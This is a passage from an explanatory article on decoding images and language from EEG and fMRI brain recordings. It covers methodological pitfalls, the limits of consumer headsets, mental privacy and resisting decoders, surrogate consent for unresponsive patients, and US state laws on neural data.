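THINGS-EEG2 guards against this error because the kinds of object in its test set never appear in training. Wang and Chen also checked for it directly by giving their decoder the recordings from just before each picture appeared. Those recordings also contain drift, so a decoder that relied on it should still have worked. Theirs scored 0.60%, about the same as guessing.

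The second error affects models that turn EEG into text. Such a model predicts each word from the EEG and from the words before it:

P(word t | words 1 to t − 1, EEG)

In several studies, researchers gave the language model the correct earlier words during testing, a practice known as teacher forcing. A model that receives "The cat sat on the" can guess the next word without any brain data. In 2024, Jo and colleagues found that such models scored about as well on random noise as on EEG. Without the correct earlier words, scores fell sharply.

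### The Stevens Institute project

Nautilus reported on a project by two physics students, Isaac Van Benthuysen and Jack Caputo. Van Benthuysen had kept a dream journal for eight years and wanted to see whether a system that decodes what people look at could later decode dreams. The participants were awake and wore electrodes on the back of the head, and the students could run the equipment in a library.

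Caputo (2026) explains the method in *I Know What You're Thinking*. One model labels the recording as a kind of object, such as a panda. A second model tries to recover the picture directly by converting the EEG into an image network's compressed form and then expanding it. This produces blobs with roughly the right colors and a vague shape. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then combines the label and the blobs into a finished picture.

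The students had hoped to avoid a diffusion model so that nothing in the picture would be invented, but they found no way to do it. Pictures made from the label and the blobs were closer to the originals, by a standard measure of structural similarity, than pictures made from the label alone. Van Benthuysen told Nautilus that they got "pretty good categorical accuracy" but that EEG lacks the fine detail needed to reconstruct the image itself.

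Neither Caputo's account nor the interview gives an accuracy figure or describes the order of the pictures, so outsiders can't tell how well the classifier worked. Caputo acknowledges that the finished pictures depend heavily on the classifier. He says Brain-IT's reconstructions are far better and attributes this to fMRI's spatial detail.

A second student report had similar findings. Khanna, at Stanford University, used the pictures from an fMRI experiment but replaced the scanner with 128 EEG electrodes. Standard methods had too little signal to work with and transferred poorly between headsets and between people.

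Caputo and some research groups hope to get around this by matching EEG to fMRI. A model would learn from people recorded with both and then convert a new person's EEG into the corresponding voxel responses, which a decoder like Brain-IT could read. This might make better use of scarce EEG data, but it cannot recover information that the electrodes never picked up. In the notation of information theory, for a picture S, an EEG recording X and any conversion g,

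I(S; g(X)) ≤ I(S; X)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. The converted scan would contain 40,000 voxel responses, most of them filled in from what is typical. Brain-IT would turn them into a detailed picture, and the detail would come from other people's brains.

### Could consumer headsets follow?

Gubailovsky's forecast of "mind reading" through a compact helmet or ordinary headphones depends on AI decoding EEG as accurately as fMRI, which would be difficult. Better AI can extract more from a recording, as the rise from 51% to 92% on THINGS-EEG2 shows, but the skull and the small number of electrodes limit how much information the recording contains.

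Cheap hardware could work, at least for research. In *Alljoined-1.6M*, Xu, Bruzadin Nunes and colleagues (2025) used a 32-electrode consumer-grade system to record 20 people viewing pictures. The system costs about $2,200, roughly one twenty-seventh of the price of research equipment. The dataset has 1.6 million viewings, more than twice as many as THINGS-EEG2, but the signal appears to be weaker. Zou and colleagues' encoder scored 0.084 on the differences between pictures in these recordings, compared with 0.214 on THINGS-EEG2. The system also uses wet electrodes, which need gel or liquid to make contact with the scalp, so a person can't simply put it on like a headset.

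The position of the electrodes may matter more than their price. When Wang and Chen tested their decoder with only the electrodes at the front of the head, its accuracy fell to 0.54%, which is chance. With only three electrodes at the back, over the visual cortex, its accuracy was 29.5%. They did not retrain the decoder for these tests, so a specialized model might do better in both cases. Still, a headband that records from the forehead looks like a poor way to decode pictures, and headphones place their electrodes around the ears. A device for decoding pictures would need good contact through the hair at the back of the head, which rests on the pillow during sleep.

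A near-term headset could plausibly recognize which of a few pictures a person is looking at, if the person saw each one many times and the headset had about an hour of their data. Reconstructing something the person only imagined or dreamed would require decoding from a single attempt, where EEG is weakest, and from a kind of brain activity that these decoders have not learned. Caputo, writing as a college senior, guesses that it will take "a good 20 years" before EEG interfaces are even remotely feasible outside research and medicine.

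## Consent and mental privacy

According to the project description for the lab's grant on CORDIS, decoding brain activity poses no risk to privacy, because thoughts do not "float" in the air and the person has to collaborate. Tommy Sprague, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told MIT Technology Review that Brain-IT's results seem very impressive, but Landymore also quotes his worry about "a way to surreptitiously extract information about what you're thinking about." In a passage that Corky reposted, the magazine reports that other scientists fear similar methods could reveal people's inner thoughts "potentially without their consent."

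Sprague's warning is conditional, so he and the applicants could both be right about Brain-IT as it exists. It is still unclear whether decoding will always require cooperation. Cooperation also does not imply consent, because people can cooperate under pressure or without knowing how someone will later use the recording.

### Resisting a decoder

The best evidence on cooperation comes from a language decoder that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published in 2023. Three people listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. To decode a new scan, the program uses a language model to generate word sequences and an encoder to predict how the person's brain would respond to each, then keeps the sequences whose predictions best match the scan. The output captures the gist of what the person heard. In an example from NIH's *Brain decoder turns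 a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet."

In *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues tested whether they could skip the hours of training by using other people's scans. They report that this made the decoder substantially worse. The results were unintelligible, according to UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023).

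The researchers also asked trained participants to resist the decoder by silently counting, naming animals or telling themselves a different story while a story played. Tang told AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, that naming animals and telling a different story worked especially well. Huth said in Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* that the decoder "just kind of fell apart entirely."

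This is good evidence that a person can defeat this decoder, but the conditions favored the participants. They were members of the lab and knew when to resist. They were also hiding a story they could hear. Hiding a memory may be harder, because a question about it can bring the answer to mind.

The decoder also had no way to overcome resistance. Huth (2023) states in *Reporting Summary* that the team did not publicly release the data from this experiment, in case someone used them to find ways around that resistance. Tang told Physics World that these protections could change as the technology improves.

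Resistance probably works because the decoder depends on attention. When participants heard two speakers at once, it reconstructed what the speaker they were attending to said. Brain-IT may depend less on attention, since the early visual cortex responds to a picture even when a person isn't paying attention to it. Someone trying to defeat Brain-IT would do better to close their eyes or move their head. To hide a mental image, they could imagine something else.

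People can also reveal things without meaning to. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* argues that implants which decode commands to the vocal muscles offer some protection, because those signals are weak unless the person tries to speak. Decoders of meaning lack this protection, and so does Brain-IT. Even in speech implants, the protection is incomplete. In one of Kunz and colleagues' experiments, participants silently counted colored shapes on a screen, and The New York Times (2025) reports that the computer sometimes picked up the numbers. The participants had agreed to the implant and the experiment, but nobody had asked them to say the numbers in their heads. The researchers could not decode complete sentences from free thought, according to *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*.

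### Calibration in about an hour

In 2023, Tang said that nobody could train a decoder on one person and run it on another. Less than two years later, he and Huth published a way to do that with 70 minutes of scans from the new person. *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) describes an earlier version of the study, in which three people took turns as the new person, with the other two as references. A converter translated the new person's brain activity into that of each reference, and decoders trained on 10 hours of the references' data then decoded the converted activity.

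| Data from the new person | Decoding score (standard deviations above chance) |
|---|---|
| 70 minutes of silent films | 8.3 |
| 70 minutes of stories | 9.2 |
| 10 hours of stories, with no data from others | 15.3 |

These scores are 40 to 46 percent lower than with full training, though Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* describes the loss of accuracy as slight.

The new person still had to lie in the scanner and watch or listen. Airhart (2025) reports in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* that the output was still unusable if the person resisted. The films matter more for consent than the time saved, because a person who agrees to watch silent cartoons would not expect the recording to help decode language. Tang and Huth call for new rights and regulations partly for this reason.

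Brain-IT's one-hour calibration could make it easier to calibrate the system to someone without their informed consent. A person would realize that something unusual was going on during 40 hours of scans, but one hour fits into a single appointment and could be presented as an ordinary vision test. Calibration still requires functional scans of the person looking at known pictures, which a routine hospital MRI does not provide.

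The scan time needed from each person could fall further. Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, transferred an encoder to a new person with 20 to 24 minutes of scans. The encoder improved as they added data from other people, so such data can partly replace the person's own. That study mapped what different brain areas respond to and did not decode anything. For decoding, however, *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that more data from each of its eight participants helped more than data from additional people.

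A person can resist decoding only during the scan. The volunteers in the Natural Scenes Dataset were scanned before Brain-IT existed, so they had no chance to resist it. The risk to them is small, because they were mostly looking at photographs that researchers had chosen. A recording of someone remembering, dreaming or answering questions would be more sensitive, and a better decoder might extract more from it years later.

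The calibrated model may also need protection, because it contains millions of values specific to one person's brain. Nobody has shown that these values reveal the person's scans, but the grant applicants warn that a network's parameters can reveal its training data, with severe implications for privacy. This is a reason to check whether scans can be recovered from a calibrated model before sharing it.

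### What a headset would change

Secret recording is hard with fMRI because the scanner fills a room and a person can spoil the recording by moving their head. An EEG headset removes both obstacles. Someone might wear one for hours to play a game or track their sleep while a company stores the data. Training a decoder without the person's cooperation is also more realistic with EEG, since some EEG decoders already work to some extent on people whose data was not used to train them.

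Reconstructing private thoughts from consumer EEG recordings remains far off, but a company could learn other things from them sooner. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* distinguishes decoding the content of thoughts from inferring traits and states, such as fatigue, attention or the risk of an illness. Consumer EEG can threaten privacy by allowing these inferences, even when no thoughts are decoded.

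Headsets may also reveal what a person recognizes. In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed volunteers pictures, such as bank cards and faces, while a consumer headset recorded their EEG. The brain tends to respond more strongly to something meaningful about a third of a second after it appears. This response made private details, such as the volunteer's bank, somewhat easier to guess. The experimenters chose the pictures and knew when each one appeared, so they didn't need to reconstruct images from the EEG.

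### Patients who cannot refuse

The argument that people can protect their mental privacy by refusing to cooperate is weakest for severely injured patients. An unresponsive patient cannot climb out of the scanner or squeeze an alarm ball, as a healthy volunteer can. Calibrating Brain-IT requires open eyes and a steady gaze, but not willingness. The patient could still think about something else, but only if they understood what was happening.

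Someone else therefore has to consent. In the United States, federal research rules allow a legally authorized representative to do so. State law largely determines who qualifies, often a spouse, adult child or parent. The representative should choose what the patient would have chosen or, if nobody knows, what serves the patient's interests. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, a study that is unlikely to benefit the patient may involve only minimal risk and burden.

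Relatives who consent on a patient's behalf can misjudge what the patient would want. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. They may predict preferences about image reconstruction less accurately, because few people have told their families whether they would let relatives see what they imagine. The relative giving consent may also be the person who most wants to see the images. Researchers could reduce this conflict of interest by deciding beforehand which questions they will ask and who will see the images.

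Locked-in people who can still move their eyes can consent for themselves and report errors, so researchers should test Brain-IT with them before turning to patients who can't. If a test later gives an unresponsive patient a reliable way to answer, one of the first questions should be whether they want to continue.

### A picture is not testimony

If a patient can't speak and the family has to decide whether to continue life support, even a perfect reconstruction of the patient's mental image would leave the family guessing what the patient wanted. Suppose Brain-IT produces a picture of a person lying in a bed. Relatives could disagree about whether the person is resting or dying, and the patient may have been remembering a hotel. Pictures have no standard way to express "stop," "not yet" or "only if I will recover." Brain-IT's training photographs also come from COCO, whose labels include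 beds and people but not ventilators.

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa describes his decoder, which produces sentences, as an interpretive interface and not a literal reconstruction of mental content. The same caution applies to Brain-IT's pictures.

Evidence that a patient is conscious can make people more likely to believe messages wrongly attributed to that patient. This happened with Rom Houben, a Belgian man whom doctors had considered vegetative for decades after a car accident. His neurologist, Steven Laureys, had found good evidence that he was conscious, and in 2009 news outlets around the world quoted messages that Houben appeared to type while a speech therapist supported his hand. To test this, Laureys's team showed or told Houben things while the therapist was out of the room. When she helped him type afterward, he could not give the right answers. The messages had apparently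 come from the therapist, probably without her realizing it.

Asking the patient questions with known answers can expose this kind of error. Relatives supply facts about the patient's life, and the people running the decoder don't know which answers are correct. The table shows how often someone would pass such a test by guessing, and how often a patient would pass if the system decoded 90% or 70% of their yes/no answers correctly.

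| Right answers needed | Passes by guessing | Passes at 90% accuracy | Passes at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 10.9% | 88.6% | 42.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 73.6% | 14.9% |
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 98.9% | 41.6% |

Twenty questions with known answers are much better than six, if the patient can stay alert long enough. The staff should mix them with the important questions, so that a lapse in attention shows up as wrong answers. They should also ask each important question in both directions ("Do you want treatment to continue?" and "Do you want treatment to stop?") and repeat it on other days. At 90% accuracy, a single answer is wrong one time in ten, but the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time if the errors are independent. Repetition doesn't help if the patient has misunderstood the question.

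Passing the test would show that the patient can answer questions about their life, but to refuse treatment, a patient generally also has to understand their condition, appreciate what the choice means for them and weigh the alternatives. Doctors would struggle to establish all of that from yes/no answers, so early uses should stick to questions such as whether the patient is in pain.

### Rules on neural data

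UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against using the technology to monitor workers. It is broad enough to cover every use proposed for Brain-IT, but it does not bind governments.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explained in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (November 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that collect or share neural data unfairly or deceptively. The commission has to proceed case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices, which are the Food and Drug Administration's responsibility.

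At least four states have added neural data to their privacy laws:

| State | In force since | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Companies need consent, but the law covers neural data only when used to identify people |
| California | January 2025 | Consumers can limit how companies use the data |
| Montana | October 2025 | Companies need consent |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Companies need consent; the law covers only the central nervous system |

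California may go further on employment. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* that companies, lawmakers and unions there were competing to shape the rules for data from brain sensors.

The state laws mainly concern consumer products, so they would apply to a company that sold a dream-reading headset. Colorado's neural-data provision might not cover that company, though, if it used the recordings only to generate pictures. The laws largely exempt regulated research on human subjects and medical records covered by federal health privacy rules. A hospital that tested Brain-IT on an unresponsive patient would therefore answer mainly to those rules and to its ethics board. The board would have to decide who could see the pictures and whether anyone could use them to decide treatment.
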